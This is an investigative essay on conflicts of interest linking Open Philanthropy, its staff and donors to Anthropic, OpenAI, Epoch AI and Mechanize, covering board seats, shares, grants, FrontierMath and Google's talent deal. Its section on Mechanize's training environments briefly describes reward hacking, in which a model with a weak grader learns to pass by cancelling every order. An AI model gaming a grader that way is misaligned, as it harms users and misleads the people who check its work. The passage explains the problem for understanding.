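Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, more than two years after his wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute. He explained that he no longer had much to do with grantmaking, and that it was "a significant problem" if people were confused about this. He wanted to get away from the power that comes with giving out money, and he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, especially since he was "married to the President of a major AI company". He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board of directors, at least for the time being.

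Leaving was a sensible way to end the confusion, but Karnofsky did it late. For more than two years, he had helped lead the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk while his wife helped lead Anthropic, a company whose conduct that work was meant to improve. He did not explain in the announcement how Open Philanthropy had handled grants that might affect Anthropic during that time.

Open Philanthropy explained even less in its own announcement. It praised Karnofsky for shaping its culture and values and for leading it to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks. It quoted his plan to study early warning signs of dangerous AI, but did not mention his marriage or the confusion about his role. Moskovitz added that other advisers probably would not have suggested AI to him and Cari Tuna at all. Karnofsky's connections matter more because he had influenced the donors' choice of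 cause as well as individual grants.

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic. The company did not announce the move, but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic intends to take as its models become more powerful.

When Karnofsky left for Carnegie, he said the idea behind such policies was to look for early signs of danger and commit in advance to pausing if adequate protections were not in place when those signs appeared. He later told an interviewer that, if he ran an AI company, he would stop when a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, rather than at a fixed level of capability. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether governments and competitors would respond or dismiss the pause and carry on.

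By 2026 Karnofsky was leading development of a new version of the policy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) quoted his case for helping companies do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", and noted that critics see such arguments as motivated reasoning. He may still be right. If competitors would ignore a pause, a company that paused might lose its influence without giving the world much more time. But then his work at Anthropic has to make up for acceleration in the ways he described in a 2025 interview, such as developing cheap safety measures that other companies copy or testing policies that regulators could later require, rather than by slowing the company down.

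### A second board seat

Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board received less attention than Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four directors. He was also Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, so he recommended grants to people who might want to criticise or regulate Anthropic. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, replied that Muehlhauser held "no financial interest" in the company.

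An unpaid director with no shares has less reason to favour growth than one who would profit from it. But directors must look after the company, and a conscientious one may come to want it to succeed even with no financial stake. The claims for Muehlhauser's board seat also need the same kind of evidence as the claims for Karnofsky's. Readers would need to know what Muehlhauser asked Anthropic to do differently, and whether it did.

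### Carlsmith's case for working at Anthropic

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and later led its worldview investigations team, which studied how soon powerful AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve and how dangerous it might be. The team wanted to make the views of Open Philanthropy's staff on AI understandable to a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff, so that this person could either agree or show where the staff were wrong. The reports Carlsmith lists meet this standard for forecasts about the technology, but none is about how Open Philanthropy's own grants affected the technology's pace.

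In November 2025 Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Two of his former colleagues had joined research groups instead that year, Tom Davidson at Forethought and Lukas Finnveden at Redwood Research. Carlsmith explained his choice in a long post. He showed it to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

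He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. In his view, leading companies are well placed to test safety methods on the most advanced models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour and support good regulation, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He accepts that it also intensifies the race and brings powerful AI closer. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but warns that anyone who tries this thought experiment should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

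Carlsmith names acceleration as a downside and weighs it against the benefits, which Open Philanthropy did not do on its 2017 grant page. He gives no estimate of either, so readers can follow his reasoning but cannot check his conclusion. He also thinks some people in AI safety have been too purist about the chance that safety work will advance capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides.

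Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, Carlsmith would not consider that a decisive reason against working there. He accepts that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing. But he thinks one person's work can push in a better direction, and he knows people who he thinks do valuable safety work at organisations more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. This is a reasonable defence of an individual career, but it is less useful to a funder that sends many people into the industry, which has to consider their combined effect, including that of employees whose work does nothing to make AI safer.

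Some campaigners think people worried about AI should concentrate on slowing or stopping its development, and can do so better from outside the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But he argues that most forms of restraint only buy time for safety research, which somebody still has to do, and that people inside companies can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He calls this a real concern and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" by adding to the problem.

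He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He believes the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else would do it anyway. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

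The argument that somebody else would do it anyway is close to Moskovitz's defence of the OpenAI grant, and it has the same weakness, because every company can make it. Carlsmith addresses this more directly than Moskovitz did. He considers whether each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, which would mean not racing. He replies that some competitors seem determined to continue whatever others do, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint. That is a fair reply about those competitors, but it does not address what the more cautious companies and their funders could achieve if they acted together.

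One reader thought the post read like a complete argument against working at Anthropic, though Carlsmith had somehow reached the opposite conclusion, and that he could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith judged the arguments differently. A third said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust Anthropic, and hoped he would help clarify this.

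### The objection about shares

Another reader asked why Carlsmith was willing to accept shares in Anthropic. The reader thought that someone who helps assess a model should not stand to lose a large sum if the assessment shows that the company should stop training or releasing it. Carlsmith had mentioned this problem in his post and promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value.

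An Anthropic employee answered that owning shares hardly affected their decisions, and that social pressure from colleagues and wanting to keep a good job influenced them more. Someone objected that people do not always notice what influences them. Another commenter saw an advantage in employees owning shares, because an employee who argues for a costly precaution is more persuasive if colleagues know that the employee will lose money too.

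Carlsmith agreed that turning down the shares would remove much of the conflict of interest, though a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But the sum was large enough that he did not want to refuse it casually. He was considering what the money could mean for his donations, his freedom to change careers, his family and possibly children. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew his role better.

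He openly acknowledged that his reasons were partly personal. The hope of giving money away complicates the conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee wrote that early staff who pledge shares to charity receive a three-to-one match on up to half of their holding. An early employee who pledges $1 million in shares therefore commits $4 million to charity. The value of that gift depends on Anthropic's success, so even an employee who wants nothing for themselves has a reason to want the company to grow.

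### Grantees and people in funded programmes

Open Philanthropy has more responsibility for the careers of people whose training it funded, because it funded that training to change what they did. Alexander Berger counted the MATS alumni on AI companies' safety teams as a success of Open Philanthropy's early grant, which suggests that its leadership sees such moves as a benefit, at least when the alumni work on safety.

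MATS reports how many of its alumni work on safety, but that figure does not show whether they speed up AI, because it combines people at companies with people at universities, charities and government bodies. Even a complete list of employers would not show what the trainees would have done without the scheme. Suppose 30 of 100 trainees join AI companies, and 20 of those would have done so anyway. The scheme has then sent ten extra people into the industry, and may also have persuaded some of the other 20 to work on safety instead of capabilities. An evaluator would have to ask trainees about their career plans, preferably before the training starts.

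The companies recruit from the same circles. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. The count is evidence of where Anthropic looks for staff, but not of how many people it hires there or what they would otherwise do.

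People also move from AI companies into jobs that Open Philanthropy funds. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Congress, government departments and research institutes. Politico reported that one fellow in a senator's office had worked at OpenAI immediately beforehand. A critic may worry that such a person brings a company's views into government, while a supporter may reply that a senator who wants to regulate AI companies needs somebody who knows how they work.

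Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to which Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021. He later became head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023 to spend on AI and biosecurity research at his discretion. That September, while still head of RAND, he became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and called him "financially disinterested".

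Matheny was an established official before he became a trustee, and nobody has shown that the grants led Anthropic to choose him. The trust he joined also exists to restrain the company's commercial motives. His appointment could be one of the better results of Open Philanthropy's network if the trust makes Anthropic more cautious, but the trust could help the company grow faster if it mainly makes Anthropic look cautious to recruits and regulators.

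### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz was one of the investors in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In his statement to Politico in 2023, he said he had invested for the same reason he funded non-profit work, to address the safety and security of transformative AI. He thought strategic investments could draw attention to these issues and help make progress on them. He promised to put any returns "entirely" back into philanthropy.

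Tuna also recalled in Forbes India's *Change agents* that the couple had supported OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that the labs would make money. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares, which Forbes valued at about $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. She said they wanted to use any large return for philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI.

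An investment, like a grant, pays for computing and researchers, and Anthropic was a new company that needed both. Moskovitz argued that other people would have funded OpenAI anyway. That argument might be at least as strong for Anthropic, because it could offer investors shares from the start. But his stated reason for investing assumes that it mattered who the investors were. If he wanted a cautious shareholder to have a say, he could cite what he asked of Anthropic, either in return for his investment or as a board observer.

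Moskovitz's expectations of Anthropic also matter. Carlsmith wrote that there is some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, though it now does. He believes the company was sincerely reluctant at first, made sacrifices to hold back and later changed its mind, which he considers different from breaking a promise. He does not name the investors, but Moskovitz was one of the earliest. If Moskovitz had the same impression, he could say that he meant to fund a laboratory that would follow the leaders and study their models. An account of the investment would then have to include when he learned that the plan had changed and what he did about it.

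In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic's growth was enriching foundations that support METR, a non-profit that tests the company's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) reported the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the transferred Anthropic shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing groups private investments together and does not name Anthropic, so outsiders cannot use it to check where the shares are.

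Forbes later estimated that the donated shares were at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At a valuation of $965 billion, they would be worth up to $7.7 billion, roughly seven times what Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. The couple gave up a great deal of money by donating them, so it would be unfair to accuse them of keeping the shares for their own profit. But if the shares are in the foundation that funds Coefficient Giving's grants, Coefficient Giving's future budget depends partly on Anthropic's value. Staff considering a grant to a campaign to halt Anthropic's work would know that, if the campaign succeeded, there could be less money for other causes such as malaria nets.

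More money from Anthropic is likely to reach the same charities. The Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) reports that the company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that about half of its employees take part in the share-matching scheme. Karnofsky has pointed out that these employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might review Anthropic's safety claims. METR told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The rule, as METR described it, does not mention foundations that own shares in those companies.

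Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, which many Anthropic employees could afford. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone cannot show this, since a funder may doubt a group's methods or its chances of success. Muehlhauser's examples of grantees who attack AI companies also count against her claim. But Coefficient Giving will find it harder to persuade rejected critics that money played no part if more of its funding comes from Anthropic shares.

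### Conflicts of interest and the pace of AI

Open Philanthropy's replies on these cases have mostly been about motives. Levine told Politico it was misguided to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". He also described the OpenAI grant as money for safety work rather than a purchase of shares. The grant bought no shares, but Open Philanthropy's grant page had described it as general support for the whole laboratory.

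Politico also reported that in 2016, before that grant, Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz ran. The two-sentence disclosure on the grant page covered Karnofsky's household but not this investment. The investment doesn't show that anybody recommended the grant as a favour, but readers had reason to want to know about it because Tuna, who shared final approval of grants with Karnofsky, is married to Moskovitz.

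Fuller disclosure would still not have answered the charge that the OpenAI grant sped up AI, because the grant could have done so even if nobody at Open Philanthropy profited from it.

| Disclosure or safeguard | What readers learn from it | What they would still need to know about the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy and cited his marriage. | He wanted to end the confusion about his role in grants. | Whether the grants he had overseen helped AI companies to move faster |
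| Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. | He did not stand to gain from its growth. | Whether Anthropic delayed or changed a release because of him |
| Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares to a non-profit. | Any profit will go to philanthropy. | What Anthropic did with the 2021 investment, and who else would have provided it |
| Carlsmith described his doubts and his financial interest. | They can allow for possible bias. | Whether his work makes Claude safer, more attractive to customers or both |

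Conflicts of interest can also arise over policies that are likely to slow AI down. Some of the experts Open Philanthropy funded supported a law that would require companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI. The researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that this would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, while Levine argued that such rules would burden the largest companies most. Whoever is right, a licence requirement is more likely to delay powerful AI than to speed it up.

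The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Ben Buchanan, who joined the White House from a Georgetown centre funded by Open Philanthropy, helped restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions. Critics saw a conflict of interest, but Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Chip restrictions would tend to slow AI development in China, though an American company might gain from weaker competition.

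Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a person's judgement about acceleration. Karnofsky guessed that OpenAI cared more about the risks than the company that might have taken its place, but readers have less reason to trust that guess once they know about his family's interests. Carlsmith's belief that Anthropic does more good than harm deserves similar caution, although he formed it before he owned shares in the company. If he gave up the shares, readers would have more reason to trust his view, but he would still have to show how much Anthropic speeds up AI and what the world gets in return.

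## 2025: Epoch AI and the founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI and announced Mechanize, a company intended to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. Most donations to Epoch, a non-profit, had come from Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI. The founders had worked for a grantee rather than for Open Philanthropy itself, so the link is weaker than in the OpenAI case. Critics still objected that money meant to make AI safer had supported people who now hoped to speed it up.

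### Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch

Epoch studies how quickly AI models improve, how much computing power companies use to train them and what might limit further growth. It also builds tests of what the models can do. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes a group that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had added the economic effects of advanced AI to the description. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Our funding*, and the purposes come from that list and the funders' pages.

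| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support for research on trends and forecasts of transformative AI |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support for research on the pace of AI progress and its economic effects |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years, for the same kind of research |
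| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics test |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | A public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The grants before April 2025 total about $13.3 million, roughly nine-tenths of the donations Epoch lists for those years. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000, and companies also paid Epoch for some of its work.

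The date of one grant, for $4,132,488, is uncertain. Epoch dates it to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025. Either way, Open Philanthropy recommended it before the three founders announced their company. The date matters mainly because it affects how much of the money Epoch still had when they left.

Open Philanthropy filed the grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so it presumably hoped that better forecasts would help people prepare. On the grant pages, which are only a few sentences long, it did not explain this, predict what the research would change, or mention that AI companies could also use it.

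Epoch AI openly acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance the state of the art, and mentions its work on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data. It calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and says it chooses projects mainly because they improve public understanding. It also tries to charge companies at least as much as an industry consultant would, so that donors don't subsidise them. These statements describe Epoch's current policy, and don't show what it told Open Philanthropy in 2022.

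### FrontierMath

Epoch's most disputed project before Mechanize was founded was FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI used it to demonstrate its o3 model, and Epoch revealed on 20 December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the test's creation. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported an Epoch contractor's complaint that many contributors to the test had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

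Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back. A company that has the answers to a test could train its model on them, or use them to choose between versions of the model, and its score would then be a weaker measure of how the model handles new problems. The 50 held-back questions provide a check on this. Outsiders comparing OpenAI's score with a competitor's had good reason to want to know about the arrangement, though it does not show that OpenAI misused the other 250 questions.

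Open Philanthropy made its own grant of $70,000 for the test about three months after the disclosure. According to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, Epoch planned to hold a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the problems, so that readers could compare AI models' scores with human results. The grant would also pay for checks that the test captured everything the models could do.

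A LessWrong user argued that Open Philanthropy was "a little on the hook" for supporting groups that build such tests because, in the user's view, researchers who turn a task at which people still beat AI into a test give AI companies a target to work towards. This is plausible, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which suggests that a leading company found the test useful. But that also means OpenAI was willing to cover the cost itself. Open Philanthropy's grant specifically for FrontierMath came after the test existed and funded a score for human mathematicians, which is much less useful for training a model than a new set of problems. Its general support may have mattered more, because it helped keep the organisation that built the test running.

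### What Mechanize sells

Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, became chief executive of the new company. Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site, lists Barnett as a former staff researcher at Epoch. Barnett said the founders were betting that AI's value would come mainly from broad automation, rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase for large numbers of brilliant AI systems making discoveries. In their announcement, the founders said existing models were too unreliable for most jobs and could not carry out long plans without going wrong.

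Mechanize tries to fix this by building training environments, which are simulations of real work, and selling them to the leading AI companies. A company puts its model into the environment and gives it a task, such as adding a feature to an application or finding a bug in its code. The environment includes a way to grade the result. The company then uses the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

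Suppose the task is to fix an online shop that charges some customers twice. The model can read the code, change it and run the program any number of times. At the end, a grading program places a hundred test orders and checks each bill. The model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to the passing attempts. The grader has to be good, because otherwise the model could learn to pass by cancelling every order, which would hurt the shop.

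Much of this resembles Epoch's work, since a test also needs a realistic task and a reliable grader. The main difference is that Epoch publishes the score so that readers can judge how capable a model is, while Mechanize's customers use it to make the model more capable. Experience building tests at Epoch would therefore have been useful at Mechanize. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered whether the new company should pay Epoch for using its tests, but there is no public evidence that Mechanize used them.

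### From start-up to Google

Mechanize began with software engineering, though its long-term goal is still to automate all valuable work. Its backers include the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had asked Holden Karnofsky about the OpenAI grant. Mechanize does not list Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz among them.

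In April 2026 the company raised another $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. One of the investors was Adam D'Angelo, who as a director of OpenAI had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

Google became interested a few months later. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that Google wanted to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup As AI Brain Drain* added that the proposed licence was non-exclusive. The new staff would help evaluate and develop Google's models.

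Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), again citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the deal for Mechanize's talent by 12 September. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind since August. The $1.5 billion figure dates from the negotiations, and Google may have paid a different amount. Within about seventeen months, a co-founder of a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded was working at one of the largest AI companies.

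### Whether Epoch was a safety organisation

In a post about the launch, an Effective Altruism Forum user wrote that it seemed "broadly bad" that people from a safety-focused organisation had founded a company that would speed up AI. The user also noted that Epoch had shared the announcement on Twitter and wished the founders luck, which looked like a quiet endorsement.

Others doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. One commenter had always thought its purpose was to find out what was happening in AI, without taking a side on safety. Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions support this reading, since they mention trends and forecasts but no work to make AI safer.

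Epoch had asked for donations on the forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024. Many of the forum's readers worry about AI risk, and one commenter thought they could reasonably have assumed that Epoch broadly shared their concern, because it had not told them otherwise. The name of Open Philanthropy's programme would have encouraged the same assumption. But neither the appeals nor the grant pages amount to a promise that Epoch's staff would not later work on capabilities.

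The founders do not seem to have hidden their opinions. A forum user who had listened to several of their podcast appearances said that in one, Besiroglu, Erdil and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, placed Epoch somewhere between universities and the AI safety community. As the user summarised it, they thought academics had good models but did not take AI seriously, while safety researchers took it seriously but had poor models. The user also thought that by the end of a long debate, Barnett and Erdil came close to openly mocking the traditional arguments about AI risk.

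Another commenter pointed out that Barnett in particular had been very open about his disagreements. The commenter argued that if Epoch's funders cared about the views of its staff, it was partly up to them to ask questions or demand some kind of guarantee, and allowed that Open Philanthropy might have done so privately. It is also unclear how much Open Philanthropy could have known when it made the earliest grants. The founders' public statements by 2025 are better evidence about the later grants than about those of 2022 and 2023.

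Some people concluded that organisations worried about AI should hire staff who share their values. Another commenter thought funders should assess the whole organisation as well as the project it proposes. Either policy would have drawbacks for a forecasting group. If Epoch employed only people who feared AI, sceptics would have less reason to trust its figures, and its researchers might miss mistakes that a colleague with different views would notice. Open Philanthropy could reasonably fund people who disagreed with it, but it then had to accept that some of them might act on their disagreement.

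### Sevilla's replies

Sevilla answered critics on the forum himself. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather more evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be transparent about this, but he had changed his mind often, and explaining every change took time.

He also viewed faster AI development more favorably than many of Epoch's supporters did, writing on Twitter that on balance he supported it "so we can benefit earlier from it". He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he worried about concentration of power and people gradually losing control over their own affairs.

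When critics treated these opinions as Epoch's, Sevilla replied that his views differed from those of his employees and the organisation. He thought a range of views was important for working out what would happen. He named two works that relied heavily on Epoch's research but whose conclusions he disagreed with: *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people, and *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Epoch AI lists a $200,000 donation from Aschenbrenner in January 2025 for a new test.

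These examples are good evidence that Epoch's work is useful to people who fear AI, but weaker evidence that a director's opinions make no difference, because a director helps choose which questions Epoch studies and which companies it works with. Epoch now publishes a list of its larger clients and donors, so outsiders can see some of those choices.

The angriest part of the discussion was about Sevilla's reasons for wanting AI sooner. He had written that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from it, and that a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to the health of his older relatives. He said he would not accept a 100-year delay to cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, since almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it made the risk 100 times smaller, but he did not think the world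 faced such a choice.

Critics replied that someone whose work affects everyone should be impartial, much as a politician should not favour a law because it helps his own mother. A defender answered that nothing Epoch did could benefit Sevilla's relatives in particular, and that Sevilla was giving more weight to people alive today than to future generations, as many people in effective altruism do. This is a fair reading of his hypothetical choice, but that view conflicts with Open Philanthropy's programme, which funds work on AI partly because a catastrophe could cut off the future. A person who gives less weight to future generations has less reason to accept a delay.

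Sevilla corrected readers who thought he was joining Mechanize, saying he was staying at Epoch as director. He said he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

### Whether Epoch should have returned money

One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change should return its unspent money or pass it on to others, but stressed that this was a question to examine, not an accusation against Epoch. In February 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so it might have been spending donations from people who expected it to hold different views. The commenter suggested asking whether donors would have funded an organisation so far ahead if they had known how it would change.

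The commenter compared this with a progressive campaign group that moves towards the political centre, and said such a group should not normally use progressives' money to promote its new position. But the commenter acknowledged that any change at Epoch was smaller, and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts and data they paid for.

The start date of one $4,132,488 grant to Epoch affects how much of it was left in April 2025. If Epoch spent the money evenly over two years, it had about $2.1 million left if the grant began in April 2024, or about $3.8 million if it began in February 2025. Either amount would have been a large refund for a group of Epoch's size, but returning it would not have slowed Mechanize, because the money belonged to Epoch and the founders had left.

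Another participant asked how clear the original understanding had to be for a refund to be due, and wondered whether 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, should also repay donors after deciding to concentrate on AI, though its funders may have supported that change. Such an obligation is especially hard to establish when a grant is for general support. Open Philanthropy had let Epoch decide how to use most of the money, and the grant pages included no condition about its staff's beliefs. Epoch also continued the research described on those pages.

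The commenter who raised the question saw a wider problem for funders. Short grants make organisations insecure and give funders a lot of power over them, but a recipient is more likely to change during a long grant. Such changes are more likely in AI than in a field like malaria prevention, because AI moves faster. A funder could reduce the problem by agreeing with the recipient beforehand what would happen if the organisation's purpose changed.

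### Whether Mechanize could speed up AI

Several people on the forum thought the alarm was excessive because start-ups usually fail. One compared Mechanize with Vicarious, which had also announced enormous ambitions and was an AI company on whose board Moskovitz had sat. They also noted that many other companies were trying to automate work, including much larger ones such as Tesla and Alphabet.

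The Google deal weakens the first part of that argument. Mechanize attracted Google's interest within a year and a half, and the talks reportedly involved more than $1.5 billion. Google evidently expected Mechanize's staff and technology to save it time or give it something it could not easily get otherwise. The high price does not prove that Mechanize sped up AI, because Google may have wanted to catch up with competitors whose models were already better at writing code. Without the deal, Google might have bought environments elsewhere or built its own.

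One of Mechanize's investors offered a different defence on the forum. He wrote that he was less worried about useful AI for ordinary jobs than about the "geniuses in a data center" that leading companies seemed to be pursuing. Another participant objected to treating capabilities as a single thing, arguing that a stronger chess program does not make a catastrophe more likely.

That distinction would have helped Mechanize more if it had started with accounting or customer service instead of software engineering, which is a large part of the work of building AI. A model that gets better at finding bugs in an online shop's software may also get better at finding them in the code that trains the next model. One critic doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy cheaply without also giving companies much of what they needed to build superhuman AI researchers.

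The critics therefore have a plausible account of how Mechanize could speed up AI, and its success since 2025 makes a noticeable effect more likely than it seemed at the launch. Nobody has measured the effect, and estimating it would require knowing which companies trained on Mechanize's environments, how much their models improved, and how soon they could have bought or made something equally good. Mechanize and its customers could provide some of this information, but Open Philanthropy probably could not.

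### The claim that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize

In one online discussion, a participant gave the impression that Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund Mechanize. Another participant called this very misleading, and the first agreed to correct it. The documented link is that Mechanize's founders used to work for Epoch, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

The participant still thought Open Philanthropy's money had probably supported early work on the company through the founders' salaries. The participant cited a tweet claiming that the founders had worked on closely related things at Epoch, and an article on broad automation from their time there, but conceded that it would be too strong to say the founders had definitely built Mechanize while Epoch employed them. Open Philanthropy had openly paid Epoch to research the economic effects of AI, among other things, so the article is not evidence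 that the founders were building a company at the charity's expense.

Open Philanthropy provided most of Epoch's donations, and Epoch gave Mechanize's three founders time to study automation, colleagues to argue with and a public reputation, which probably helped them start the company and persuade investors. They might have founded a similar company without Epoch, though perhaps later or with less success.

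### Open Philanthropy's response

No public statement by Open Philanthropy, its staff or Moskovitz about the departures has come to light. The closest thing to an explanation is a set of clarifications that Luke Muehlhauser posted in late 2024, in which he mentioned Epoch and warned against reading a grant as an endorsement. These could help defend the Epoch grants, but he posted them some months before the founders left.

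Open Philanthropy had less to explain here than in the OpenAI case, where it had a seat on the board. It could still have published a short statement answering several questions that only it and Epoch can answer, such as whether it knew of the plan before the announcement, whether it had ever discussed the founders' views with Epoch, and whether it considered the outcome a downside of the grants.

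Epoch AI lists the amounts of Open Philanthropy's later grants and, for the smaller ones, what the money was for, but not what the funder thought about Mechanize. The $8.5 million grant dates from the same month as Mechanize's launch, but Epoch gives no day, and Open Philanthropy's staff may have decided on it well before. Epoch asked for another $3 million in its *Epoch impact report 2025* for a more ambitious version of its 2026 plans. Coefficient Giving then gave about $26.1 million in 2026, more than the $21.8 million it had given Epoch in all previous years. The funder may have seen nothing wrong with the departures, or it may have disliked them and still wanted Epoch's data. It may also have received private assurances from Epoch.

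## 2023 to 2026: mistakes admitted and practices changed

There is no known statement by Open Philanthropy about Mechanize, but Alexander Berger has used the organisation's annual reports to admit several other mistakes. Those reports are the natural place to look for a verdict on the OpenAI grant and for evidence of how the organisation responds when it thinks it was wrong.

### Mistakes in the annual reports

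*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reported more than $650 million in recommended grants, far more than in any earlier year. Its contents list has no heading for mistakes. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) added a section called "Some lessons learned", and most of the lessons were about acting too slowly.

The most detailed lesson concerned lead poisoning. Staff had considered lead exposure as a possible cause to fund since 2019 and commissioned a report on it that came out in 2021. They didn't start work in earnest for another two and a half years, and made only three grants in the meantime. Berger went through the decisions behind the delay in enough detail that readers can disagree with him about any of them. At first, staff thought GiveWell already had the problem covered. Later they spent nine months on further research, and then put off hiring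 someone until they had settled their budgets. He wrote that each decision had seemed reasonable by itself, but he called the result a mistake.

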